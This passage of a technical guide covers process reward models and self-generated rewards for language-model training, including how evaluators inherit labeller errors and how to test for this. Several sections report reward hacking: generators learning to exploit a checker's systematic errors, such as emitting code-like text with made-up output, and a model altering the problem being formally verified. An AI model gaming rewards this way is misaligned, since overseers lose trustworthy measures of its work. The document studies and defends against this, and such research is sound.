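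The vote can also come from different wordings of the same question. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports that, on three Qwen models, voting accuracy stayed stable with this method but declined sharply with ordinary majority voting. Rewording can expose an answer that depends on the phrasing, but it would not expose a false belief about cosines.

### Confidence as the reward

Some methods don't use a vote at all and instead reward a model for confidence, measured, for example, by the average probability it gives to its own words. A model that is confident in a false cosine identity then gets a high reward for using it.

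He and colleagues compared majority voting with four confidence rewards, and all five showed early gains followed by decline. Rewarding the product of the word probabilities favoured very short answers, because every extra word lowers the product. Rewarding low average uncertainty led to repetition, since a repeated phrase is easy to predict. Majority voting and a measure called self-certainty, which compares the model's predictions with a uniform guess, declined most slowly.

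The team also trained the model on 25 MATH problems one at a time, with confidence as the reward. The model's answer changed between right and wrong on only three of them. On the other 22, it became surer of the answer it already had. However, training on single problems where the model's favoured answer was mostly wrong could correct its answers to two other problems. An improvement on a benchmark therefore doesn't show that the rewards on the training problems were right.

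### A reward from another family's model

*Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (Gorbett and Shirazi, May 2026) replaces the model's own confidence with that of a verifier, a model from another family. The reward is the log-probability that the verifier assigns to the generator's response. This reward needs no answer key and also works for open-ended requests, which have no single answer for a vote to count.

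They trained small generators from four families, mostly with a Gemma verifier, and had GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 compare the responses before and after training. The trained versions won 52.5% to 71.4% of the comparisons, with ties counted as half. With Qwen2.5-0.5B as the generator, the choice of verifier made a clear difference:

| Verifier | Win rate against the untrained model |
|---|---|
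| Model with random parameters | 55.8% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B itself | 63.0% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 70.0% |

A separate run that rewarded the generator's own confidence won 58.0%. The result favours a verifier from another family, but the Gemma model was also much larger than the Qwen verifiers, which had at most 1.5 billion parameters. The comparison therefore changed both family and ability, as did most of the earlier ones.

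The reward also doesn't measure correctness. If $\pi$ is the generator and $v$ the verifier, the average reward for a whole response is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\log v] = -D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,v) - H(\pi),$$

where the first term penalises differences from the verifier and the second penalises variety. The highest reward goes to a generator that always writes the verifier's most probable response. If that response contains a mistake, the generator learns it, even if it didn't make the mistake before. Gorbett and Shirazi saw no such drift, but they didn't test long training runs, and win rates on open-ended requests would be unlikely to reveal a false step in a proof.

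### Gains under random rewards

The 55.8% for a verifier with random parameters is a reason for caution about all of these results. Training on its scores still helped a little, even though they contain no information about which answers are good. *Spurious Rewards* (2025), which Gorbett and Shirazi cite, had already found that Qwen's mathematics models can improve under reinforcement learning with random rewards. Since random rewards don't indicate which answers are right, the improvement must come from something else, such as training that brings out skills or memorised answers the model already had.

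Most of the training runs described here used Qwen models, and other families can behave differently. In majority-vote runs by He and colleagues, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40, while Qwen2.5-1.5B lasted until about step 200. Wilson and colleagues found that a confidence reward, corrected for response length, had an alignment of 0.94 to 0.97 with the answer key on Qwen models but only 0.76 to 0.79 on Llama models. Those Llama models had also been tuned to follow instructions, so family may not be the only cause of the difference.

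A developer who sees a gain from a self-generated reward should repeat the run with random rewards and with a generator from another model family. If even a few hundred problems have known answers, it's also worth tracking how often the reward agrees with them. In He and colleagues' runs, that agreement fell while the reward kept rising.

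## Testing the finished evaluator for inherited errors

Developers usually test a finished PRM with best-of-N, which checks only final answers, so an evaluator that has learned its labeller's mistakes can still do well. If a mistake leaves the final answer intact, approving it doesn't lower the evaluator's score. If a mistake changes the answer but appears in all N samples, every evaluator fails because there is no right answer to pick. In Zhang and colleagues' best-of-8 test, all eight samples were wrong on 25.3% of problems, so those problems couldn't be used to tell which PRM was better.

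### What best-of-N misses

Zhang and colleagues checked by hand solutions from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct that reached the right answer. The reasoning was flawed in 5.1% of these solutions on GSM8K, 11.9% on MATH, 27.4% on OlympiadBench and 43.4% on Omni-MATH.

They then compared how well four PRMs located the errors in such solutions, using the cases in ProcessBench, with how well the same PRMs did at best-of-8. The last three columns differ only in how they turn step scores into one score for the solution:

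| Training labels | Errors located in right-answer solutions | Best-of-8, product of scores | Best-of-8, lowest score | Best-of-8, last score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd's rollouts | 3.8% | 64.3% | 64.9% | 65.4% |
| Zhang and colleagues' rollouts | 22.2% | 65.9% | 64.1% | 66.7% |
| Judge | 26.2% | 65.3% | 65.6% | 65.3% |
| People | 38.2% | 64.9% | 65.6% | 64.7% |

With the usual product of step scores, best-of-8 ranks the last three PRMs in the opposite order to the step-level test. The best-of-8 ranking also changes with the scoring method, since scoring each solution by its lowest step score puts the PRM trained on Zhang and colleagues' rollouts last. The differences are small, and only one of the twelve results beats the majority vote (66.2%).

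A PRM can get a lower best-of-N score because it is good at finding errors. Suppose only one of eight solutions reaches the right answer, and that solution contains a false step. A PRM that detects the false step may give a higher score to a wrong-answer solution whose mistake it missed, which counts as a failure. A PRM that misses both mistakes is more likely to pick the right answer.

Choosing PRMs by best-of-N may also favour those that mainly judge the final answer. Zhang and colleagues counted how often a solution's lowest score fell on its last step, which usually states the answer. This happened 44.5% of the time for Math-Shepherd's PRM and over 50% for the two EurusPRM models, compared with 17.5% for their own 7B model. If the lowest score were equally likely to fall on any step, it would fall on the last step of an eight-step solution 12.5% of the time.

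*PRMBENCH* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) found a similar mismatch with a different benchmark. It compared seven PRMs on step-level errors and on best-of-8 selection from solutions by QwQ. The rank correlation (Somers' D) was −0.05, so the two tests agreed on the order of about half of all pairs of PRMs, as they would by chance. Math-Shepherd's PRM had the lowest step-level score, 47.0, but beat the Qwen PRM at best-of-8 by 74.3% to 73.4%. Seven PRMs are too few for a precise correlation, and their best-of-8 results all lay within 2.4 points.

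Flawed reasoning behind right answers still occurs in much newer models, though the flaws may matter less. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) studied solutions by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to hard physics questions. Of 154 solutions with right answers, 24 contained a false step, but the argument for the answer failed in only two of these. The other errors were in abandoned or repaired lines of work, side remarks, or calculations that didn't affect the requested result.

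A step-level test can also give high scores to an evaluator that only checks final answers. In Yeadon and colleagues' data, a checker that only compared the final answer with the key would average 88.8% over flawed and sound solutions, more than any of their eight model judges achieved without the key, but it would miss all 24 flawed solutions with right answers. Giving the judges the key raised the share of wrong-answer solutions they flagged by 30 percentage points, but there was no evidence that it helped with those 24. A test of reasoning should therefore withhold the key from the evaluator and report results for right-answer and wrong-answer solutions separately.

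### The ceiling that false acceptances set

False acceptances limit what selection can achieve, however many solutions the generator writes. Suppose an evaluator simply accepts or rejects each solution, and the developer picks at random among those it accepts. Let $p$ be the share of solutions that are right and $\alpha$ the share of wrong ones that the evaluator accepts. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, prove that if the evaluator accepts every right solution, the accuracy of the chosen one approaches

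$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)\alpha}$$

as the number of samples grows. Out of $N$ solutions, about $Np$ are right and $N(1-p)\alpha$ are wrong but accepted. Drawing more samples increases both groups in proportion, so the mix stays the same.

With $p = 0.3$ and $\alpha = 0.2$, the ceiling is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.14), or 68%. The next table compares this evaluator with one that accepts no wrong solutions but rejects half of the right ones. It counts a problem as failed if the evaluator accepts nothing:

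| Samples | At least one is right | Accepts 20% of wrong solutions | Rejects 50% of right solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 76% | 61% | 48% |
| 8 | 94% | 68% | 73% |
| 16 | 99.7% | 68% | 93% |
| 64 | 100% | 68% | 100% |

More samples make up for false rejections but not for false acceptances. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that false rejections only slow selection down, but this holds only when there are no false acceptances. An exact formula by Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, covers both kinds of error. If $\beta$ is the share of right solutions that the evaluator rejects, the ceiling becomes

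$$\frac{p(1-\beta)}{p(1-\beta)+(1-p)\alpha}.$$

An evaluator with both faults in the table could therefore never exceed 52%.

These calculations give every problem the same false-acceptance rate. If the same average error is instead concentrated on one fifth of the problems, the evaluator accepts every wrong solution there and none elsewhere. The ceiling is then 30% on those problems and 100% on the rest, which averages to 86%, 18 points higher than before. A developer comparing averages would choose this evaluator over the first, even though on the affected problems it is no better than picking a solution at random.

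Model judges' errors cluster on particular answers. Iyengar analysed verdicts by eight model judges on 11,015 wrong answers to MATH problems and found that a third of the answers were accepted by at least six judges. On average, the judges accepted wrong answers 50.7% of the time. If all eight had that error rate and erred independently, only about 15% of the answers would have been accepted by six or more.

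In practice, the developer picks the highest-scoring solution instead of choosing at random among accepted ones. Iyengar shows that with many samples, accuracy then approaches the share of correct solutions at the top of the score range. A rare mistake can dominate that range. Suppose 30% of solutions are correct and score 0.95, 1% are wrong because of a false identity and score 0.99, and the rest score below 0.5. With a threshold of 0.5, this evaluator accepts only 1.4% of wrong solutions, and random choice among accepted solutions would be at most 97% accurate. But choosing the highest-scoring solution picks one with the false identity 4% of the time with four samples, 47% with 64 and 92% with 256. Developers testing for inherited errors should therefore examine the wrong solutions that score highest.

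### How often PRMs accept wrong steps

Song and colleagues built PRMBench, which measures false acceptances directly. They had GPT-4o rewrite fully correct solutions from PRM800K to introduce particular kinds of error, such as a contradiction between steps or a missing condition. The benchmark has 6,216 items and 83,456 step labels. Volunteers checked a tenth of the items and judged over 92% of the changes correct.

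The next table combines results from Song and colleagues and Agrawal and colleagues. ThinkPRM and GenPRM write out a check before giving a verdict, and GPT-4o is a prompted judge:

| Evaluator | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHFlow-DeepSeek-8B | 95.0% | 87.0% | 8 points |
| ReasonEval-7B | 95.5% | 78.8% | 17 points |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 95.4% | 69.3% | 26 points |
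| ThinkPRM-7B | 83.3% | 49.1% | 34 points |
| GPT-4o | 82.9% | 41.8% | 41 points |
| GenPRM-7B | 52.3% | 26.1% | 26 points |

The false-acceptance rate partly reflects how strict an evaluator is. GenPRM accepts far fewer wrong steps than the Qwen PRM, but it also rejects almost half of the correct ones. The difference between the acceptance rates for correct and wrong steps is the same for both evaluators.

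The rates also overstate how much false mathematics these evaluators accept. About a quarter of PRMBench's items test for redundant or circular steps. Song and colleagues note that redundant steps don't affect correctness. The Qwen PRM scored 49.0 out of 100 on redundancy, compared with 66.3 to 78.5 on the four kinds of factual and logical error.

Agrawal and colleagues trace much of the leniency to unbalanced labels. In PRM800K, 73.1% of steps are correct but only 14.2% of whole solutions are, because most flawed solutions begin with several correct steps. They retrained the Qwen PRM on pairs of steps, one correct and one incorrect, that follow the same opening. Its false-acceptance rate fell from 69.3% to 47.1%, while its false-rejection rate rose from 4.3% to 12.7%.

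The benefit was much smaller on ProcessBench, which contains mistakes that models made on their own. After three stages of this training, the PRM located more of the errors in the benchmark's MATH problems (72.6%, up from 67.0%) but passed fewer of the correct solutions (82.0%, down from 91.1%), so F1 went from 77.2 to 77.0.

PRMBench is therefore useful for measuring leniency, but it can't show whether a PRM inherited errors from its labeller. GPT-4o planted the benchmark's errors, which may differ from the ones a Qwen generator makes and a Qwen labeller misses. A PRM can also accept many wrong steps because its training data contained few wrong ones, even if every label was right.

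### Which label errors the PRM learns

As in the relabelling example, a PRM that can't distinguish certain steps learns to give them all the same score, the average of their labels, because that score minimises the cross-entropy loss.

If the labeller accepts a random 20% of wrong steps and rejects a random 20% of correct ones, a PRM trained on enough data learns to score wrong steps at 0.2 and correct steps at 0.8. A threshold of 0.5 then separates them without error, even though a fifth of the labels were wrong. Random errors leave correct steps scored above wrong ones as long as the labeller's two error rates add up to less than 1.

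Now suppose the labeller's false acceptances all fall on one recognisable kind of wrong step, which makes up a fifth of all wrong steps. The average label is 1 for these steps and 0 for other wrong steps, so the PRM learns to approve all of them. The labels have the same false-acceptance rate as before, but the PRM now has the blind spot from the ceiling example. Real PRMs fall between these two cases because they generalise from similar steps and retain some of what they learned in earlier training.

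*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) suggests that training can even strengthen a pattern in the labels. It studies preference models, which score whole responses by how much people would like them, and reports that modest regularities in the training data can lead to a heavier reliance on the same features in the trained model.

The distinction between random and systematic errors matters again when a generator trains against the finished evaluator. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) calls an error random if, given the true verdict, it doesn't depend on the question or the response, and systematic if it depends on some property of the response. A generator can learn to trigger only systematic errors, by producing the property they depend on.

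Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested this with arithmetic problems and a checker whose errors they controlled. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, and tracked true accuracy alongside the reward:

| Error in the checker | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random false acceptances or rejections, at 20% or 50% | Slower improvement, similar final level |
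| Rejects right answers written in a common format | Slower improvement, similar final level |
| Accepts wrong answers that are close to the true one | Stops improving too early |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | Stops improving too early |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | Falls to nearly zero |

When the checker had the "python" error, the model learned to write code-like text followed by a made-up output. The checker's average error rate at the start didn't predict the result. One pattern of false acceptances caused a collapse, while a version with strictly more false acceptances only made accuracy level off.

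The experiment planted errors in a final-answer checker, so it doesn't show how large the effect of an inherited mistake would be. But an inherited mistake has the features that made the planted errors harmful, and a generator related to the labeller may not have to discover the mistake, because it already makes it.

A shared error can also reach the PRM through its base model. If the base model treats the false cosine identity as true, and few training labels contradict it, the PRM may score the identity as correct even though its labeller never did. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) gives evidence that such tendencies can survive training, though it studies values rather than mathematics. Preference models built on Llama favoured words about personal agency, while those built on Gemma favoured words about relationships with others. Training both on the same data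 brought them closer together, but models built on Qwen still differed from the other two families after 100,000 preference labels.

### A test with three factors

To find out whether an evaluator's errors are inherited, a developer needs to separately vary the family of the labeller, the family of the PRM's base model, and the family of the generator whose solutions the PRM grades. With two families, A and B, this takes four PRMs, one for each combination of labeller and base model. All four train on the same solutions, labelled by one family or the other, and each grades solutions from both families. The two labellers should be about equally accurate, as should the two base models. The test solutions need human labels showing which steps are wrong.

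The invented figures below show how to read the results. Each is the share of wrong steps that the PRM accepts:

| Labeller | Base model | Steps by generator A | Steps by generator B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 38% | 29% |
| A | B | 33% | 34% |
| B | A | 32% | 31% |
| B | B | 27% | 36% |

On generator A's steps, PRMs with labeller A accept 6 points more than those with labeller B (35.5% compared with 29.5%). Part of this gap may exist because labeller A makes PRMs more lenient in general. On generator B's steps, where labeller B is the related one, PRMs with labeller B accept only 2 points more than those with labeller A. Averaging the two differences gives a 4-point effect from using a related labeller. The other 2 points on generator A's steps come from labeller A's extra leniency. The same calculation for base models gives a 5-point effect and no difference in leniency.

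A developer running the three-factor test should also set thresholds so that each PRM accepts the same share of each generator's correct steps. In Iyengar's data, 16 of 19 reward models passed wrong answers by a 70-billion-parameter Llama model more often than wrong answers by an 8-billion-parameter one. After he adjusted the thresholds so that 90% of each generator's right answers passed, only 9 of the 19 did. The larger model's answers had scored higher whether they were right or wrong.

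A higher false-acceptance rate with a related labeller fits inheritance but doesn't establish it. The stronger evidence is whether the PRM errs on the same steps as its own labeller. To check this, the developer runs both labellers on the test steps and sorts the steps by which labeller accepted them. Take the two PRMs with base model B and suppose they grade 1,000 wrong steps by generator A (again, the figures are invented):

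| Which labeller accepts the wrong step | Steps | PRM with labeller A accepts | PRM with labeller B accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 150 | 105 (70%) | 105 (70%) |
| Only A | 250 | 150 (60%) | 50 (20%) |
| Only B | 100 | 20 (20%) | 60 (60%) |
| Neither | 500 | 55 (11%) | 55 (11%) |
| Total | 1,000 | 330 (33%) | 270 (27%) |

The first PRM accepts 64% of the steps that labeller A got wrong and 12.5% of the others. Inheritance explains only part of this difference, because some of those steps are simply hard. The second PRM never saw labeller A's labels, yet it accepts 39% of the same steps and 19% of the others. The two middle rows control for difficulty, because both PRMs are tested on the same steps and only their training labels differed. Each PRM accepts 60% of the errors that only its own labeller made and 20% of those that only the other labeller made, so the inherited part is 40 percentage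 points.

Steps that both labellers accept are harder to interpret, because either set of labels would have taught the PRM the same mistake. A fifth PRM, trained from the same base model on human labels for the same solutions, would help show how much the labels contribute. If it accepted 45% of these steps instead of 70%, the labels would account for 25 percentage points.

ProcessBench could supply the test steps. Zheng and colleagues' counts for each generator add up to 1,480 flawed solutions by Qwen models and 741 by Llama models, each with the first error marked. Qwen2.5-72B divided the solutions into steps and checked final answers, but people labeled the errors. For other subjects, *LSR-Ben* (2026) offers human-marked first errors in logic and science.

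Detecting a 4-point difference in false acceptances with 80% probability takes about 2,100 wrong steps per group if the groups are tested on separate samples, and usually fewer if every PRM grades the same steps. The comparison on steps where the labellers disagree needs less data if the effect is concentrated there. For example, about 290 steps per group are enough to detect a difference between 30% and 20%. The developer should also repeat each training run, because two PRMs with identical labels and base models can still differ by a few points.

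Exact error locations are less reliable than these calculations assume. When physicists and a pair of debating models each named a first wrong step in Yeadon and colleagues' solutions, they agreed only 51.4% of the time. A useful check is whether the results hold on solutions where the annotators agreed from the start.

### The closest experiments

No published experiment appears to isolate how a related labeller affects a PRM's false acceptances. The closest is in *RewardBench 2* (2025), which tests preference models rather than PRMs. It compares how models built on Tulu, Llama and Qwen rate text from each family. Each group ranked its own base family's text slightly higher than the other groups did, and this held when models were separated by training data.

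The training data also had an effect, since models trained on Tulu's preference data favoured Tulu's text more than models trained on another dataset did. This suggests bias can enter through both the base model and the data. But the two datasets differ in more than who supplied the labels, and preferring familiar text isn't the same as accepting a false step.

The most direct evidence on copying errors is still Goel and colleagues' finding that students avoided about 72% of the labeller errors they were capable of avoiding. But the study used ordinary language tasks, and its comparison doesn't show whether students would have copied another labeller's mistakes less often.

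The experiments with PRMs each cover only part of the design. Zhang and colleagues changed the labelling method but used Qwen models throughout. Yazdani and colleagues changed the generator's family while keeping the labels and base model fixed. Agrawal and colleagues used their PRMs to choose among solutions by Qwen and Llama models, but they scored only the final answers.

A developer could partly test for inherited errors without training anything, by comparing the Qwen PRM, which has a Qwen labeller and a Qwen base, with the RLHFlow PRMs, which have Llama bases. The developer would run them all on ProcessBench, set the thresholds as described, and split the false acceptances by the generator's model family. If the Qwen PRM missed relatively more of the Qwen models' errors than the RLHFlow PRMs did, relatedness would be a likely cause, although the result couldn't separate the labeller's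 influence from the base model's.

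## Adding evidence that does not come from related models

If an evaluator has inherited its labeller's mistakes, more labels from the same models won't correct them. An answer key supplies outside evidence, but only about final answers. Four other sources can check the steps themselves:

| Source | What it can check | Main cost | How model error can re-enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Any step they can follow, including the choice of method | Expert time | They see a model's verdict first and defer to it |
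| Calculator or code | Arithmetic, algebra and units | A query for every step | A model writes a query that doesn't match the step |
| Proof checker | Whether a formal step follows from its premises | Formal problems, or a translation into formal language | The formal statement differs from the informal one |
| Planted errors | The kinds of error that someone chose to plant | Usually low once the program exists | A model chooses the errors or approves the original steps |

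People can check the widest range of steps, and human labels gave the best error detection when the Qwen team compared them with labels from rollouts and an LLM judge. But human labels still contain mistakes. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (Pisano and Navigli, 2026) points out that annotators qualified for PRM800K by agreeing with reference labels more than 75% of the time, so up to a quarter of the labels could be wrong.

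### Calculators and code

The third step of the cosine example equates cos 208° with cos(180° − 208°). A calculator gives −0.88 for the first and 0.88 for the second, which shows that the step is false however many models accept it.

In *GroundedPRM*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) used checks of this kind to build about 40,000 training examples from MATH problems. They prompted a language model to write solutions, turned each step into a query for the calculation service Wolfram Alpha, and recorded a verdict $v_i$ of +1 or −1. In an example on the project page, a solution adds nine quiz scores and gets 570. GPT-4o, acting as judge, accepted the sum, but the tool rejected it because the correct total is 630.

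The training label also depends on what happens after the step. It is the sign of

$$v_i + \frac{1}{T-1-i}\sum_{j=i+1}^{T-1} d_j v_j + \beta F,$$

where $T$ is the number of steps, $d_j$ and $\beta$ are weights, and $F$ is +1 if the final answer matches the key and −1 if it doesn't. Suppose all the weights are 1. If the tool rejects a step but every later step passes and the final answer is right, the total is −1 + 1 + 1 = 1, and the rejected step counts as correct. The formula can therefore bring back the false acceptances that the tool had removed.

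Even so, combining the tool's verdicts with final answers worked better than using either alone. Average ProcessBench F1 was 39.7 with both, 35.0 with only the tool's verdicts and 1.7 with only final answers. Math-Shepherd's PRM scored 31.5. According to Zhang, Wu and colleagues, the tool catches arithmetic errors but often misses deeper logical flaws. The labels may not explain all of the improvement over Math-Shepherd, because the new PRM also writes an explanation before each verdict. Without the explanations, its F1 was only 28.8.

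They also compared their labels with equal numbers of human-labeled examples from PRM800K, using the same base model. Training on 10,000 examples gave a score of 35.0 with the tool-based labels and 25.9 with the human labels. With 40,000 examples, the scores were 39.7 and 39.0. The score with human labels rose almost three times as much, so it would probably have overtaken the other with more examples.

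Code can also run normally and compute the wrong thing. A physics solution might put the initial velocity into a formula that needs the final velocity, and its arithmetic and units would still be right. *Neuro-symbolic PRM* (Zi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested ordinary Python execution on 100 longer MATH problems, and on 21% of them flawed logic ran without raising an error.

In their own system, a program checks the arithmetic, units and format of each step, and a PRM judges only whether the step uses the right principle and quantities. Average ProcessBench F1 was 68.8 for the PRM alone and 74.2 with the program. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) gives another reason to keep such checks running after training: a generator can learn to game a learned evaluator.

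### Proof checkers

A proof checker tests whether a step follows from its premises. Suppose the premises are $A$, $A\to B$ and $B\to C$, and a solution infers $C$ from $B$ and $A\to B$. A solver looks for a case in which both premises of that step are true and its conclusion is false:

$$B \land (\lnot A \lor B) \land \lnot C.$$

Such a case exists, so the step is wrong, even though $C$ follows from the full set of premises. Rollouts would probably have reached the right answer, and the step would have been labeled correct.

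*Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a version of this method called FoVer. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B wrote formal solutions to logic problems, and Qwen also wrote formal proofs for grade-school word problems. The solver Z3 and the proof checker Isabelle then labelled 40,000 steps, half as correct and half as wrong. FoVer needs one model call per solution, whereas rollout labelling typically needs eight per step.

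Kamoi and colleagues trained PRMs on these labels, again starting from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The generators and base models were therefore the same, but the labels did not depend on either model's estimate of whether a step was correct. The tests used ordinary mathematics from ProcessBench and measured AUROC, the chance that a PRM scores a random correct step above a random wrong one. AUROC rose from 67.4% to 77.3% for Llama and from 75.9% to 85.8% for Qwen.

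Those comparisons are with the same models before any PRM training, so any reasonable set of step labels might have produced some of the gain. Selection improved much less. Best-of-7 accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks rose by 1.7 points for Llama and 1.4 for Qwen. The formal training also made the Llama PRM too strict in places. For example, it lowered a step's score from 1.00 to 0.68 for rounding 5.444… to 5.44, although the rounding did not harm the solution.

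Pisano and Navigli took their labels from planning problems, such as stacking blocks or delivering parcels. They scored about 985,000 possible moves with rules and a planning program, without needing a language model or graphics processors. An impossible move gets 0, a move into a dead end 0.25, one that forces backtracking 0.5, a legal but inefficient move 0.75 and an optimal move 1. The middle scores measure progress rather than truth, since a detour contains nothing false.

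They added these steps to existing training sets, with the following effect on average ProcessBench F1 for PRMs built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B:

| Existing labels | Without planning steps | With planning steps |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd's rollouts | 30.4 | 44.0 |
| PRM800K (human) | 60.6 | 62.9 |
| The Qwen team's filtered labels | 73.5 | 73.6 |

Planning data helped most where the existing labels were worst. Adding it also made the training sets larger, so label quality may not be the only cause. The Qwen team's PRM barely changed on mathematics but improved from 28.2 to 31.8 on the non-mathematical parts of MR-Ben, a benchmark covering subjects such as medicine and logic.

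Exact labels on one kind of problem don't guarantee accuracy on another. *VeriBound* (2026) derives an upper bound on a PRM's error on new tasks. The bound depends partly on the checker's accuracy, but even with a perfect checker it depends on the PRM's training error, how much the new tasks differ from the training tasks, and how far training moved the PRM from its starting point.

### When the checker certifies the wrong statement

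The planning problems and FoVer's logic problems are already formal, so they need no translation. FoVer's word problems begin in ordinary language, and their conditions and candidate answers need formal versions before Isabelle can check a proof. Most solutions that a PRM grades are also in ordinary language. A model usually has to translate them, and the checker then tests only the translation.

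In the cosine example, the wrong step is cos 208° = cos(−28°) = cos 28°. A translator that makes the same mistake may take the first equality, which is false, as given and submit only the second. Since cos(−28°) = cos 28° is true, the checker approves the step. The resulting label is wrong, but it looks more trustworthy than a judge's opinion because it came from a reliable tool.

An illustration in *GroundedPRM* has a similar weakness. The step simplifies an equation and concludes that $x = 14$, but Wolfram Alpha is used to solve the problem's original pair of equations. This check confirms the value of $x$, but it would also have passed a faulty simplification that happened to end at 14.

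There is little evidence on how often translation fails. In Zi and colleagues' system, a small Llama model extracts the given quantities and their units from each question. It got all of them right for 95.2% of questions, so for roughly one question in twenty, the program was checking a solution against the wrong facts.

Training can make this worse if the generator controls the formal statement. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes training a model to write programs together with proofs that they work. It warns that reward can rise because the model has changed the problem being verified while still passing the checks against cheating.

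No separate translator is needed if the generator writes in a form that a program can read. *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026) trains a model to do this, then extracts each claim and compares it with known facts. Where translation is unavoidable, a person can compare a random sample of formal statements with the original steps. This is easier than checking the mathematics because the person only has to decide whether the two mean the same thing.

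### Planted errors

If a program adds an error to a correct solution, the developer knows where the solution first goes wrong. Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, start with a chain of logical steps that a symbolic prover has verified. They change one step, for example by reversing a rule, and recompute the later steps as if the false conclusion were true. For most error types, the prover confirms that the changed conclusion doesn't follow from the earlier steps. They then add a natural-language version of the chain to the training data.

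Training Llama-3.1-8B on 20,000 of these examples raised its average ProcessBench F1 from 4.1 to 19.2, which is still low. Chi and Wang say their templates may not cover the errors that models make in open-ended reasoning. An evaluator can therefore learn to detect every planted error and still miss the mistakes that its generator and labeller share.

Planted errors also help screen judges. On Chi and Wang's examples, Gemini 3.1 identified the first wrong step 82.5% of the time, GPT-5 57.5% and Kimi-K2.5 10.3%. A judge that misses simple logical errors is a poor choice of labeller, but passing this test doesn't show that a judge will catch a particular generator's mistakes.

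Zi and colleagues plant errors that their checking program can't detect. They replace a formula with another from the same field, or a quantity with a different one in the same units, and a solver recalculates the result. This gives the PRM examples of the mistakes it has to catch because the program can't. However, GPT-5.2 both proposed the errors and judged which of the original steps were correct. If GPT-5.2 accepts a false principle, steps that use the principle enter the data as correct examples. A script could choose the swaps at random instead, but someone would still have to verify the original steps.

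For questions about images, *RelPRM* (2026) uses program-verified edits, some that change whether a step is true and some that shouldn't. Training rewards the PRM when its scores change after the first kind of edit and stay stable after the second.

### Where to spend a small budget of human labels

Suppose a developer has rollout and judge labels for a million steps and can afford 1,000 human checks. The error rates below are invented, and the developer wouldn't know them in advance:

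| Verdicts of the two methods | Steps | Share that are wrong | Wrong steps | Human checks | Wrong steps found, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 800,000 | 3% | 24,000 | 400 | 12 |
| They disagree | 150,000 | 50% | 75,000 | 500 | 250 |
| Both reject | 50,000 | 90% | 45,000 | 100 | 90 |

Disagreements are the best place to look for labels to correct. A check there is about 17 times as likely to find a wrong step as a check on a step that both methods accept. But a developer who checked only disagreements would miss all 24,000 wrong steps that both methods accept. These are a sixth of all the wrong steps, and the agreement filter keeps them all, labeled "correct".

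Shared errors look like confident agreement, so part of the sample must be drawn at random from the steps that every model accepts. With 95% confidence, $n$ random checks estimate an error rate $p$ to within about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For 400 checks and a true error rate of 20%, the 95% margin of error is 3.9 percentage points. In the example above, 12 errors in 400 checks would give a 95% interval of about 1.6% to 5.2%. If 300 checks find no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is about 1%, because a sample with no errors would occur only 5% of the time at that rate ($(1-p)^{300} = 0.05$ gives $p \approx 1\%$).

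These figures assume independent steps. If the 400 steps came from 50 solutions, eight from each, and errors within a solution had a correlation of 0.3, they would give about as much information as 129 independent steps, and the margin of error would grow from 4 points to 7. It's safer to take one step from each solution. Annotators shouldn't know that the models accepted the step. If annotators miss 30% of wrong steps, finding no errors in a sample of 300 puts the upper limit on the true error rate at 1.4%, not 1%.

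A random sample with no errors puts an upper bound on the total error rate but can easily miss a rare kind of mistake. If one false identity accounts for 0.1% of accepted steps, 300 random checks will miss it 74% of the time. Anyone worried about a particular topic, such as trigonometry, needs a separate random sample from it.

Uncertainty can be used to select which solutions to label and where to start rollouts. In *Uncertainty-Based Methods for Automated Process Reward Data Construction and Output Aggregation*, Han, Buntine and Shareghi (2025) had Llama, Qwen and Mistral models write 32 solutions each to MATH questions. They measured uncertainty from the probabilities a model gave to its own words, and kept the most uncertain solutions, two with right answers for every six with wrong ones. In the wrong-answer solutions, they ran rollouts first from the steps where uncertainty rose most,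 since errors are likely there.

This concentrates the work on difficult cases and can make training more efficient. Like Duan and colleagues' selection, it will miss false steps that the model confidently accepts, so it is a bad way to find shared errors. If a solution's final answer is right, Han and colleagues also label every step as correct without checking the steps. Some of these solutions will contain wrong steps, as ProcessBench's annotators found, and the share may well be higher among the most uncertain solutions.

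A developer can use the two kinds of selection together. Random checks can be used to estimate how many errors the models share, and may turn up a few examples. The developer can then use targeted searches, extra human labels or planted errors to get enough similar cases for training.

### A procedure for builders and auditors

1. Record the lineage of every model used, including any that split solutions into steps, translate them or plant errors. Note each model's base, its teachers and whether it trained on the questions. If two labellers turn out to have a common base or teacher, count their agreement as weaker evidence and check more of the steps that both accept. Treat a model of unknown origin as related.

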